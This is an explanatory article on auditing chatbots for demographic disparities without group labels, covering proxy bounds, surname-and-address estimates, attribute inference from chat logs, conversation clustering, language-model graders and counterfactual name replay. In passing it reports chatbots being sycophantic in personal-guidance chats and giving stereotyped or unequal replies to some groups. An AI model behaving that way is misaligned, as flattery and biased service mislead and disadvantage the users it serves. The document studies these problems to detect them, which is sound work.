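In the rich neighbourhood, where 30 of the 100 residents belong to B, the second lender approved 73 people, so between 3 and 30 of them belong to B. In the poor neighbourhood, where 70 residents belong to B, it approved 27 people, so between 0 and 27 of them belong to B. In total, the lender approved between 3 and 57 of the 100 members of B. The other 43 to 97 of its 100 approvals went to the 100 members of A. The gap could therefore range from 94 points in favour of A to 14 points in favour of B.

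| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| True gap in favour of A | 40 | 10 |
| Threshold estimate | 100 | 46 |
| Weighted estimate | 40 | 18 |
| Bounds | exactly 40 | −14 to 94 |

The bounds are exact for the first lender because the neighbourhood fully determines the outcome. They would also be exact if the neighbourhood fully determined the group. If 95% of the rich neighbourhood belonged to A and 95% of the poor one to B, and the numbers of approvals stayed the same, the second lender's gap would have to be between 36 and 56 points.

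In practice, proxies are often too weak to show whether a disparity exists. Kallus and colleagues calculated bounds on the gap between groups in 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies. All the intervals contained the true gap, but they were wide and also included zero. The bounds were much narrower in a study of doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, because the proxies included genetic variants that predict both ethnicity and the right dose.

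Auditors who need a single figure can get one by adding an assumption. Xin and colleagues describe a method that assumes surnames are unrelated to outcomes among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded characteristics. That assumption is plausible for a model that does not receive names, but less so if staff see the names and may react to them.

### Whether fairness between proxy groups helps real groups

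An organisation might tolerate a poor estimate of the gap if treating proxy groups more equally also helped the real ones. In *Proxy Fairness* (2018), Gupta, Cotter and colleagues tested this at Google by making classifiers fairer to proxy groups and then checking the effect on the real groups. One classifier predicted incomes from American census data. The researchers adjusted it so that the share of each racial group predicted to have a high income matched the share that actually did. This reduced the average error across the sexes from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points. Adjusting for sex likewise reduced the average error across racial groups from 3.7 to 2.2 points. The researchers were surprised that race and sex worked as proxies for each other, because the two are only weakly related.

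The benefit almost disappeared when they instead tried to make the classifier equally good at recognising people with high incomes in every group. Adjusting for race reduced the disparity between the sexes only from 6.0 to 5.6 points, and adjusting for sex reduced the disparity between racial groups only from 8.7 to 8.5. In the 2025 hospital experiment by Luo and colleagues, a method based on feature clusters did not reduce the disparity between ethnic groups at all. An organisation without group labels cannot tell whether an adjustment has helped, so equal outcomes between proxy groups are weak evidence of equal outcomes between real ones.

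### Guessing from chat logs

A chatbot company has its users' writing even when it lacks their real names or addresses. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, measured how much that writing reveals. In February 2026 they collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's age bracket, gender and country. They used an openly available language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to remove messages in which people stated these facts about themselves. The same model then guessed the attributes of the remaining 1,057 users from their other messages.

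Zaman and Garimella scored the guesses with F1, a measure out of 1 that combines the share of a group's members that the model finds with the share of its guesses that are right. The model scored 0.86 for country (compared with 0.26 for always guessing the most common answer), 0.76 for gender (0.52) and 0.51 for age (0.23). It usually settled on the right country or gender within the first 5% of a history. In a test on 212 Indian users, it also scored 0.71 for religion, which BISG cannot estimate.

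Accuracy varied widely between groups, which the average scores do not show. The model correctly identified 89% of the men but classified about half of the 360 women as men, and it put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the correct age group. It also misclassified about half of the Pakistani users and a quarter of the Nigerian users, often as American or British. Its explanations suggest that it associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and modern interests with young people.

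Errors like these can make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose a chatbot answers 30% of women's questions wrongly and 10% of men's, and the gender-labelling model's mistakes are unrelated to the quality of the answers. In Zaman and Garimella's data, 24% of the people whom the model labelled women were men, and 21% of those it labelled men were women. An auditor who trusted these labels would find error rates of about 25% and 14%, a gap of 11 points instead of the true 20.

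If the model's mistakes in estimating gender depend on what people ask about, the estimated gap can have the wrong sign. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, and half of the women ask technical questions. The chatbot answers 40% of those women's questions wrongly and 10% of everyone else's, so the error rate is 25% for women and 10% for men. If the model reads every woman who asks technical questions as a man, the apparent rates are 10% for women and 20% for men, because the worst-served women are counted as men. Similarly, the bad experiences of users aged 45 or over would count towards younger age brackets.

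An auditor can try to correct the totals without relabelling anyone. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses quantification, which estimates how many people in a set belong to a group without deciding which ones do. If the model correctly labels 50% of women and mislabels 8% of men as women, and it labels 29% of badly served users as women, then about half of those users are women, because 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 8% = 29%. This simple correction assumes that the model's error rates are the same for well served and badly served users. In the example with technical questions, the model misses 80% of the badly served women and only 40% of other women, so the correction would fail.

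### Asking a sample and matching records privately

To measure those error rates, an auditor needs some people whose group is known. The simplest source is a small survey of users who agree to take part. Chen and colleagues note, for example, that American lenders may invite applicants for most loans to state their race voluntarily for compliance checks. A survey can cover almost any attribute, including religion and disability, and the auditor can use the answers either to calibrate a proxy or to measure the group gap directly.

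However, volunteers may differ from other users. Zaman and Garimella's participants were younger, more comfortable with technology and more fluent in English than the general population of their countries. Small groups are a problem here too. If a chatbot gave bad answers to 20% of the 59 oldest users, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way.

Companies can also compare outcomes with demographic records without seeing anyone's answers. For example, a survey firm encrypts each person's answer as 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. Some forms of encryption let the company add up the answers of the people its system flagged without decrypting them. The survey firm then decrypts only the total. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that secure protocols for such comparisons were lacking, but companies have since built some. In 2024, LinkedIn's researchers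 published a method for its American members that combines BISG with a survey in which a small share of members reported their race or ethnicity. The method uses secure two-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data, and adds random noise to make it harder to learn anything about an individual from the result.

Private matching protects the records but does not make them more accurate. If the encrypted labels come from BISG, the result still contains BISG's errors.

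### How these methods compare with clustering

| Method | Data needed | Groups it can name | Main kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Recorded features and outcomes | None without outside information | Clusters mix groups or hide small ones |
| Surname and address | Names, addresses and population tables by group | Groups in the tables, mostly racial and ethnic | Mistakes depend on where people live |
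| Bounds | Outcomes and group membership in separate datasets with shared proxies | Groups in the second dataset | The range is often too wide to show who is worse off |
| Guesses from writing | Chat histories and a language model | Any group the auditor asks about | Stereotypes put atypical members in the wrong group |
| Consented sample | Answers from volunteers | Any group people are willing to state | Volunteers differ from others, and small groups have few members |
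| Private matching | Group labels held by another party and a way to link them to outcomes | Groups in those labels | Wrong labels or failed matches |

If an American company has names and addresses and wants to check for racial disparities, weighted BISG estimates are probably a better starting point than clusters. Clustering is more useful when the auditor does not know which group to check, or when the affected people, such as recent movers, share no typical surnames or writing style.

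The two methods can also be combined by adding up BISG probabilities within a cluster to estimate its racial composition. In the Dutch audit, this information came from official statistics. Such totals can be fairly accurate even when many individual guesses are wrong. Across all the CFPB's mortgage applicants, the probabilities added up to 11,516 Hispanic applicants, 4% more than the number who reported being Hispanic. In the EU, the limits on inferring ethnicity would apply to this step too. Comparing the Hispanic members of a cluster with the rest would still require a consented sample.

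## Clustering a chatbot's conversations to look for unequal treatment

The Dutch rule gave each student one risk category, so an auditor could compare a single result per person. A chatbot doesn't produce a single result per user, because it might refuse one request, answer another wrongly and answer a third at great length. Whether any of this is bad depends on what the user asked. The company may also know little about its users beyond what they wrote and a few account details, such as the plan they pay for. The auditor therefore has to derive both the clusters and the bias metric mostly from text.

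### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, already clusters conversations on a large scale. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool for studying how people use and misuse Claude without having staff read their chats. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. It works as follows:

1. Extract facets, which are properties of a conversation such as its topic, language or number of messages. A program can count messages, but a language model has to read the conversation to find the topic. The model describes the user's request in at most two English sentences, without names or other proper nouns.
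2. Turn each description into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. Cluster the embeddings with k-means. There can be thousands of clusters. Anthropic keeps the exact number secret, because it could help people who coordinate abuse to stay too small for a cluster of their own.
4. Describe each cluster. A stronger model gets 50 random descriptions from the cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside it, and writes a title and summary that fit only the first set.
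5. Build a hierarchy. The model proposes broader categories for neighbouring clusters, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to the best category and renames the categories to fit their contents. It repeats this until only a few dozen remain at the top.

Analysts can then colour a map of the clusters by another facet, such as the share of conversations in Spanish. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

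The test of Clio used 19,476 conversations that Claude wrote in 15 languages about 20 known topics. Clio formed its own small clusters and then matched each one to a topic. This put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. It fell to 84% on a second set about harmful topics, partly because Claude was evasive about them.

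Invented conversations are probably tidier than real ones, but Clio also did well in a manual check of real chats. Reviewers judged 93% of the descriptions of 100 random chats accurate, and found that on average 3% of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong there. Clio is evidently good at recognising topics, but these tests did not examine whether its clusters match demographic groups.

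Clusters built from short English descriptions without proper nouns are likely to match demographic groups poorly, because the descriptions lose most of the user's dialect, spelling and place names, which might reveal a group. A question about visas in Hindi and the same question in English should end up in the same cluster. This helps an auditor compare similar requests, but not separate users into groups. Tamkin and colleagues mention that Clio can also cluster by other attributes, such as the user's prompting style, which might preserve more of these details.

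### What an audit could use

Tamkin and colleagues mention that an analyst might colour the clusters by their share of refusals, but they report no refusal rates by cluster or by language.

Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations, made different errors in different clusters. A language model scored each of 500,000 sampled conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. Across clusters, the average score and the share of flagged conversations had a correlation of 0.71. Clusters with many flags but low scores suggested false alarms, including on requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

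The false alarms about CVs could affect groups unequally, because members of a group that uses Claude more for job applications will get more mistaken flags. Tamkin and colleagues did not examine who the users were, and they compared the flags with the scores only by cluster, not by language. Their method would also miss a bias that the classifiers and the scoring model share, since the flags and scores would agree if both treated some dialect as threatening. The model's scores correlated at 0.84 with human scores on 200 conversations, but 200 is too few to check individual dialects.

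A comparison of Claude conversations by language found differences in what people asked about. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese, for example, were more likely than average to discuss care for the elderly. The comparison didn't measure how good Claude's answers were.

### Choosing the unit and the features

An audit of a chatbot could count messages, chats or users. Counting messages provides the most data but gives talkative users too much influence. The 47 transcripts from the companion app Replika in *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) averaged 564 turns, but the median was only 30.

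A group gap is a difference between people, so the final comparison should normally give each user equal weight. But someone may ask about tax one day and poetry the next, which makes clusters of chats more coherent than clusters of users. A sensible compromise is to cluster chats but treat all of a user's chats as one unit in the statistical test. If each user contributes $m$ chats whose outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, then $n$ chats carry about as much information as

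$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten chats per user and a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 chats are worth only about 270. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) avoids this problem by using one chat per user, which cut a sample of 1 million chats to about 639,000.

The features should come from the user's messages. Clio's model also takes the replies as input, and two of the three sample descriptions in its instructions mention how the chat went. In one, the assistant needed several attempts, and in the other, it refused. If many descriptions mention refusals, k-means will tend to group refused chats together and inflate the gap, just as Amsterdam's version of HBAC can do by clustering on errors. Chu and colleagues embedded only the users' messages, but even those can contain the outcome, because people complain about bad answers. Using only the first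 message would be safest, but it would discard most of the text.

### Outcome metrics for open-ended replies

A refusal is the closest equivalent to a flag in a fraud check. But a chatbot should refuse some requests, so the useful metric is how often it refuses harmless ones. Someone has to judge which requests were harmless, and Clio's concern score could serve as a first approximation.

Correctness is a better measure of service, but it only applies to questions with checkable answers. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) suggests comparing correctness and the number of turns per conversation between dialects, with Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot as an example. Turns are easy to count but hard to interpret, since a student may keep writing out of confusion or interest. Answer length is also ambiguous, because a short answer may be inadequate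 or exactly what the user wanted.

Treatment can also differ in tone. In the guidance study, Anthropic used a model to check for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in about 38,000 chats in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. Sycophancy appeared in 9% of the chats overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic sorted the chats into nine preset topics instead of discovering clusters. Sycophancy in chats about spirituality might affect religious users more than others, but the study does not cover users' religion. Anthropic used what it learned about relationship chats to train its next models. In a stress test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often on that topic as Opus 4.6, though other changes in training may have contributed.

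A chatbot's tone can differ between groups without either tone being obviously worse. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. For each conversation, a model recorded which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, Claude expressed. After controlling for the task, the topic and the user's own values, Anthropic found that Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, may therefore get different impressions of how good it is.

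When a chatbot responds differently to two groups of users, it can be unclear which group is worse off. A clustering audit therefore needs a metric that defines which outcomes are worse, and the auditor should choose it before looking at the results. For conversations about business plans, the metric could be whether the reply failed to mention a serious flaw in the plan.

### When the grader is a language model

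Grading thousands of chats by hand is too expensive, so most auditors would use a language model. Its errors can create a gap between clusters or hide one. Let $t_k$ be the true share of bad replies in cluster $k$, $a_k$ the share of these that the grader detects, and $f_k$ the share of good replies that it wrongly marks as bad. The measured rate is then

$$q_k = a_k t_k + f_k(1-t_k).$$

Suppose 20% of replies are bad in both a cluster of English chats and a cluster of Bengali chats, and the grader never marks a good reply as bad. If it detects 80% of the bad replies in English but only 50% in Bengali, the measured rates are 16% and 10%. An auditor would wrongly conclude that Bengali speakers get better replies, and more data would make this false result look more certain. Human reviewers can estimate the grader's detection rate $a_k$ and false positive rate $f_k$ from a sample of each cluster,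 which lets the auditor solve for the true rate of bad replies $t_k$.

Errors this large are realistic. Chu and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to sort replies into types and compared its labels with those of two human annotators on 300 exchanges. Gemini found about 80% of the follow-up questions but only about 30% of the replies in which the chatbot set a boundary, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere. By Gemini's labels, such replies grew from about 1% to 2.5% of GPT-4.1's replies over four weeks. Claude Opus 4.8's labels for the same conversations also showed an increase, but from 2.9% to 6.0%.

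The reliability of labels may also differ between groups of users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from four countries, includes a check of its labels on about 50 items per country. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, one set of labels scored 0.72 for Brazil but 0.44 for Nigeria. With such small samples, part of that difference may be due to chance.

Language models that grade text also tend to give higher grades to longer answers and to answers from their own model family. If a chatbot writes longer replies to one cluster, those replies could get higher grades without being better. Using another company's model as the grader helps with the model-family bias but not with the length bias, which auditors can check for by comparing grades among replies of similar length.

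The wording of the grading question can also skew the results. In its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small, and recommends adding an explicit "nothing notable" option. Anthropic also warns that Claude's cluster descriptions sometimes overstate safety issues, partly because the instructions favour titles that clearly describe harm. An auditor who reads only the titles could therefore think the problems are worse than they are.

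Such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the chats. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside teams tested their questions on WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude chats, which contain less casual and creative writing. Anthropic removed all the results of one question from the University of Oxford's data because it strongly suspected the wording had misled the model.

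### Testing and reading the worst clusters

The auditor should set aside all the chats from some users for testing, so that the same person's chats don't appear in both parts of the data. The auditor should also finalize the grading question before looking at the test chats.

People should then read chats from the worst clusters. Chu and colleagues had a model name each cluster from the ten transcripts nearest its centre, but Domino's results on bird photographs showed that typical members can misrepresent the whole cluster, so it is safer to read chats chosen at random. A pattern that appears in none of 50 random chats probably occurs in fewer than 6% of the cluster. The readers should also see chats on similar topics from other clusters, without being told which cluster each chat came from, because they will probably see bad service if they expect it.

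Several of these steps have precedents in work on real conversations. The others extend methods from audits of tables and images:

| Step | Published example with real chats |
|---|---|
| Cluster chats by what users ask | Tamkin and colleagues; Chu and colleagues |
| Compare an outcome between topics or clusters | Anthropic, with preset topics; Chu and colleagues, with clusters |
| Check the grader against people | Tamkin and colleagues and Chu and colleagues, for the data as a whole |
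| Correct for the grader's errors in each cluster | None: extrapolation |
| Test cluster gaps on held-back users | None: extrapolation |
| Have people read the worst clusters | Tamkin and colleagues, to find misuse; extrapolation for poor service |

### Comparing clusters, age and gender in companion chatbots

Chu and colleagues came closest to a full audit, because they had both conversation clusters and demographic data. They studied about 47,000 turns. Users donated 98 transcripts from Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and 47 from Replika. Another 386 transcripts came from an experiment in which 110 people talked weekly to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for four weeks.

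Gemini put each user message into one of five states, such as asking for help or not being vulnerable, and each reply into one of seven types, such as advice or a follow-up question. The researchers then estimated how likely each type of reply was in each state using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that best explain the chatbot's behaviour. Overall, this method predicted replies about as well as simple frequencies did.

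K-means split each platform's transcripts into two clusters. Character.AI's were coding help and personal disclosure, GPT-4.1's were casual chat and emotional support, and Replika's were introductions and a mix of venting and roleplay. The clusters were fairly distinct on Character.AI but overlapped heavily on the other two platforms.

With five states and seven types of reply, each comparison of two groups involves 35 differences. The researchers made seven such comparisons on each of the three platforms, for 735 differences in total. They tested the 518 for which both groups had at least 20 messages in the relevant state. Twelve differences were larger than five percentage points and remained significant after a correction that limits the share of false alarms among the findings. Five also passed a stricter correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm.

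| Groups compared | Of the 12 | Of the 5 | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation clusters | 6 | 5 | 46 points less advice in Character.AI's personal cluster than in its coding cluster |
| Age groups | 3 | 0 | 37 points less advice from GPT-4.1 to the middle third than to the youngest, during distress without an outside cause |
| Psychological risk or attachment to the chatbot | 3 | 0 | 28 points more advice from Replika to strongly attached users, during distress with an outside cause |
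| Women and men | 0 | 0 | none |

Differences in topic explain the largest gap between clusters, so the gap is not evidence that the chatbot treated users unequally because of who they were. The gap concerns messages in which users were not vulnerable. In the coding cluster, many of these messages presumably asked for technical help, while Chu and colleagues found small talk and roleplay when they looked more closely at the personal cluster.

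The age differences are harder to explain by topic, but they do not rise or fall steadily with age. When people asked GPT-4.1 for help, those aged 28 to 36 got 28 points less advice than younger users, while those over 36 got 30 points more than the 28-to-36 group. Chu and colleagues treat these results as exploratory.

Finding no gender differences is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the groups on the two companion apps had at most 20 people each. GPT-4.1 did agree with women's stated beliefs 19 points more often than with men's, but this difference was not statistically significant after the corrections. The intervals for GPT-4.1 are probably too narrow, because the researchers resampled transcripts as if they were independent, although each participant in the experiment contributed three or four on average.

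Chu and colleagues analysed clusters and demographic groups separately, so their results don't show whether someone with only the clusters would have noticed the differences by age.

### What AI laboratories have published

No AI laboratory is known to have published an audit that clusters real conversations and then checks whether some demographic groups get worse service, though OpenAI, Google or Microsoft may have published a less well-known one. Anthropic's 2026 studies are not such audits. The outside teams in Anthropic's pilot each analysed about 250,000 conversations to study how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them. The comparison of values between languages is the closest to a disparity audit, since language is a proxy for nationality and ethnicity. Anthropic leaves the effects of age, profession and region to future research.

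*How People Use ChatGPT* draws on ChatGPT histories donated by volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The researchers are releasing each conversation's cluster together with the user's age, gender and country, which the laboratories have not done. Anyone can use these data to calculate how many women or older people each cluster contains. But the cluster labels describe only what people asked, so they don't measure how well ChatGPT answered. An auditor could add outcome rates for similar clusters from another source, but this would give only the part of a gap between groups that comes from their asking about different things, and only for people like the volunteers.

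## Separating the effect of who is asking from what is asked

A gap between clusters of chats is hard to interpret because chats cluster mainly by topic. In the earlier example of a tax office's help service, one group got wrong answers three percentage points more often than another only because it asked more questions about inheritance. The same gap could arise if a chatbot treated one group slightly worse on every topic. An auditor who knows only the clusters can't tell these explanations apart, and so can't tell whether the developer should improve the inheritance answers or stop the chatbot from reacting to signs of who is asking.

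### How much topics and demographics change advice

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, compared the two influences by asking language models the same questions at the end of thousands of different conversations. The conversations came from two datasets whose participants had reported their own demographics. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. Participants chose what to discuss, although in about 60% of cases the organisers asked for something controversial or related to the person's values. The Community Alignment Dataset supplied another 26,521 conversations with 1,220 people in India and the United States, three-quarters of which began with one of 560 ready-made prompts.

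The researchers used 50 questions in each of five domains: government benefits, medical care, legal rights, politics and salaries. One salary question came from a public relations specialist with five years' experience and a job offer in Washington. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B answered each question with yes, no or a dollar figure. For each conversation, the researchers averaged the 50 answers in each domain. The questions never changed and the models always picked the most likely next word, so any difference in the answers had to come from the earlier conversation.

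Of 240 comparisons between demographic groups, 136 showed a statistically significant difference, but the differences were small. Where the salary gap was significant, the two groups furthest apart differed by $342 on average and by $883 at most. In the other domains, the average gap in the share of yes answers ranged from 0.66 percentage points for legal questions to 2.22 for benefits, and the largest gap was 4.86. One different answer out of 50 changes that share by two points. Individual conversations differed far more, by up to $20,000 in recommended salary and up to 50 points in the share of yes answers.

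Part of that contrast is simple arithmetic, because averages over hundreds of people always vary less than individuals do. A fairer comparison looks at pairs of PRISM users. The table shows how far apart Gemma's salary recommendations were, on average, for two users:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,483 | $1,677 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

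Two people from the same group who discuss the same topic still differ by $1,483. A different topic adds $173 to $194 to that difference, while a different group adds only $4 to $25. Topic therefore matters more than group, but most of the variation comes from something else. PRISM's topics are 22 broad clusters, so a single topic may include quite different conversations.

Topic explains more of the variation in answers when topics are defined more narrowly. In the Community Alignment data, Neplenbroek and colleagues treated each ready-made prompt as a separate topic, then predicted the answers from topic, demographics and features such as emotion, politeness and readability. Together, these predictors explained 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations. Conversations about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while those about budgets or job hunting lowered it. Topic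 was the strongest predictor for every model and domain in this dataset. It usually was in PRISM too, but not for Qwen's answers on salaries, politics and benefits.

The models probably did not work out who the users were. When asked to guess each PRISM user's demographics from one conversation, a larger model, Kimi K2.6, did better than always naming the most common group for only two attributes, gender and English proficiency. It never guessed that anyone was 55 or older. Zaman and Garimella's model had more success with gender, but it had people's complete chat histories.

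### Why differences between topics can still harm a group

Younger PRISM users talked about job hunting more often than older ones, and the models recommended lower salaries after such conversations. This helps explain why younger users got slightly lower recommendations on average. Suppose 30% of younger users and 10% of older ones discuss job hunting, and doing so lowers the recommendation by $2,000. The average recommendation is then $400 lower for younger users than for older ones, even if the model has no information about their ages. Similarly, users in Europe and the Americas talked about pets more often, and after such conversations the models more often recommended seeing a doctor for the same symptoms.

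Topic accounts for only part of the differences between groups. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their regressions, the influence of demographics typically fell by about 15%. This figure may understate the role of topic in ordinary use because it includes the Community Alignment data. That dataset's organisers assigned its ready-made prompts at random, so the topics of those prompts could hardly reflect who the users were.

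An auditor who clusters chats by topic therefore has to decide when topic justifies different treatment. The topic of the current question usually does, since a chatbot should answer questions about tax and grief differently. But the answer usually shouldn't depend on the topic of an earlier question. For example, the going rate for a public relations job is the same whether or not the applicant has just asked about luxury hotels. If the auditor compares groups only within topics, the estimate leaves out the between-cluster part of the group gap, and with it any harm that arises because groups ask about different mixes of topics. It is safer to report both the within-cluster and between-cluster parts, and to argue separately about whether the between-cluster part is justified.

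An auditor could also adapt the experiment to work without demographic data by adding the same questions to a sample of chats from each cluster and comparing the answers. Any gap between clusters would show that earlier topics affect advice they should not affect. The gap might be larger or smaller in real use, because the added questions would not follow naturally from the chats, and few people ask for salary advice as a single number.

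Telling a model to reflect on possible biases does not reliably reduce group differences. In PRISM, this instruction cut the number of significant differences for Llama and Qwen from 16 to 9 on political questions, but only from 15 to 14 on benefits, and the number for salaries stayed at 18.

### Replaying a prompt under another name

Counterfactual replay keeps the topic fixed by sending a model the same prompt with only a marker of the user's group changed. The best-known example is an OpenAI study of ChatGPT, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). First-person fairness is fairness towards the user rather than, for example, towards a job applicant whose CV the user is screening.

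ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and at the time of the study it had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats. The researchers took 1.1 million first messages from real chats and generated replies as if the user had a name typical of women or men, or of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. They used only first messages because a different reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

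To protect privacy, the researchers removed personal information from the messages and had another model, GPT-4o, analyse them. It produced statistics and general descriptions, so people did not have to read large numbers of private chats. The people who checked GPT-4o's judgments saw only prompts from public datasets. GPT-4o also sorted the messages into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code, but only 30% of messages fitted any of them.

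The main measure was the net rate of harmful stereotypes. GPT-4o saw two replies to the same prompt, one for a woman's name and one for a man's, without knowing which was which. It judged whether giving one of them to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. If $F$ is the share of pairs in which the real assignment matched the stereotype and $R$ the share in which it was the reverse, then

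$$H = F - R.$$

Subtracting $R$ removes differences that arise by chance. One user asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT picks education for half of women and half of men, 25% of pairs will match the stereotype and 25% will reverse it, so $H$ is zero. If it picks education for 60% of women and 40% of men, $F$ is 36%, $R$ is 16% and $H$ is 20%. The researchers withheld from GPT-4o which group got which reply because it otherwise labeled nearly every difference harmful, often even after they had swapped the groups.

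For all six models in the study, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% in a random sample of chats. It was above 2% when the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote stories, but the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The quality of replies, such as accuracy or clarity, did not differ significantly by gender or race.

The results for race are less certain because GPT-4o's ratings of racial stereotypes matched human ratings less closely. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. Eloundou and colleagues concluded that models from other companies were not substantially better graders. But the largest Llama model they tried reached 0.69 for Hispanic names, so a different grader might have produced different results for that group.

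Harmful stereotypes were about twice as common when the user's name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from instructions the user had written. An auditor should therefore supply the name the same way the real product does.

OpenAI still used a narrower version of the test for its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). Each of the more than 600 prompts follows a message in which the user gives a male or female name. GPT-4o was still the grader, and the card has no results by race. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.0101, compared with 0.0072 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.0093 for GPT-5.2 Instant, but the differences were not statistically significant.

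OpenAI chose prompts that had produced a lot of bias in an older model, GPT-4o mini, so these scores don't show that stereotypes have become more common since 2024. OpenAI divides the scores by ten to approximate ordinary use, but that adjustment is probably less accurate for newer models, which may show bias on different prompts.

### What a change of name misses

Changing only the name leaves the rest of the message as it was, so an audit that finds no effect of names does not rule out an effect of dialect. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that groups also differ in how they write and what they write about, and that their method cannot detect bias from either. They mention earlier research in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users with limited English or little education. Research from 2026 cited by Neplenbroek and colleagues found that a user's conversation history and an explicit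 statement of their group affect answers differently.

In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) tried to vary only the writing style of a question. They had one language model rewrite the same question as if a white woman, a white man, a Black woman or a Black man had asked it, and a second model answer each version. When the task was to predict a person's income from census data, the second model was right 60% of the time for the Black woman's versions and 70% to 75% of the time for the others.

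For prompts without a correct answer, the researchers grouped the answers into four clusters with k-means and compared how each group's answers were spread over them. Let $p_c$ and $q_c$ be the shares of two groups' answers in cluster $c$, and $m_c$ the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$D = \tfrac12\sum_c p_c\log_2\frac{p_c}{m_c} + \tfrac12\sum_c q_c\log_2\frac{q_c}{m_c}.$$

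With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 if the two groups' answers are spread identically across clusters and 1 if they never share a cluster. If one group's answers are split evenly between two clusters and the other's are split 80 to 20, it is about 0.07. The largest divergence in the study was 0.28, which fell to 0.22 after the researchers removed demographic cues from the prompts.

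This is weak evidence about real dialects. The rewritten prompts were caricatures. One, supposedly from a Black woman, began with "Hey girl" and misspelled "education". The rewriting model then added a long refusal to use stereotypes, which Zhong and colleagues left in the prompt, and the wrong answer that followed may have been a reaction to it. To remove demographic cues, they told the rewriting model to write as "another person" instead of as a member of a particular group. If a divergence of up to 0.22 remained even then, much of the original 0.28 could have been random variation. A better test would have speakers of a dialect rewrite the prompts and other speakers confirm that the meaning had not changed.

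Research on implicit personalisation examines whether a model infers who the user is from indirect clues. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, generated 14,000 conversations from templates. In some, the simulated user talked about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically associated with one group. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, on users who had stated their group, then applied them to users who had not. In all three models tested, stereotypical topics shifted the internal state towards the associated group, especially for gender and race. This sometimes happened even when the user had stated a different identity. For example, one model treated a man who discussed clothing design as a woman. Steering the internal state back towards the stated group largely countered the effect.

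The effect seems weaker in real conversations. The simulated users brought up as many as six stereotypical items in a row, which few people do. When Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues trained probes on real conversations, the best ones scored only about 0.7 out of 1 at telling two equally common groups apart, where guessing would score about 0.5. An auditor could still use the templates to replay a conversation with a different topic, changing an earlier remark about miso soup to one about bread and leaving the final question the same.

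### Using clusters to decide what to replay

Clustering can locate bad outcomes without explaining them. Replay can show whether a marker causes a bad outcome, but the auditor has to know which prompts to try. OpenAI's results show why the choice of prompts matters, since the average over random chats gave no hint of the problem with GPT-3.5 Turbo's stories. OpenAI found it by sorting chats into tasks, but 70% of the messages fitted none of them. Clusters could cover the rest. A combined audit could work as follows:

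1. Cluster chats by what users ask, find the clusters with the worst outcomes, and confirm the gaps on users whose chats did not help form the clusters.
2. Sample prompts from those clusters and from a few ordinary ones, leaving out any that already reveal the user's group.
3. Send each prompt to the chatbot with markers of different groups, using several names or phrasings for each group.
4. Have a grader who cannot see the marker judge the replies by the same bias metric as in the first step.
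5. Compare the markers within each cluster, and correct for the number of clusters and markers tested.

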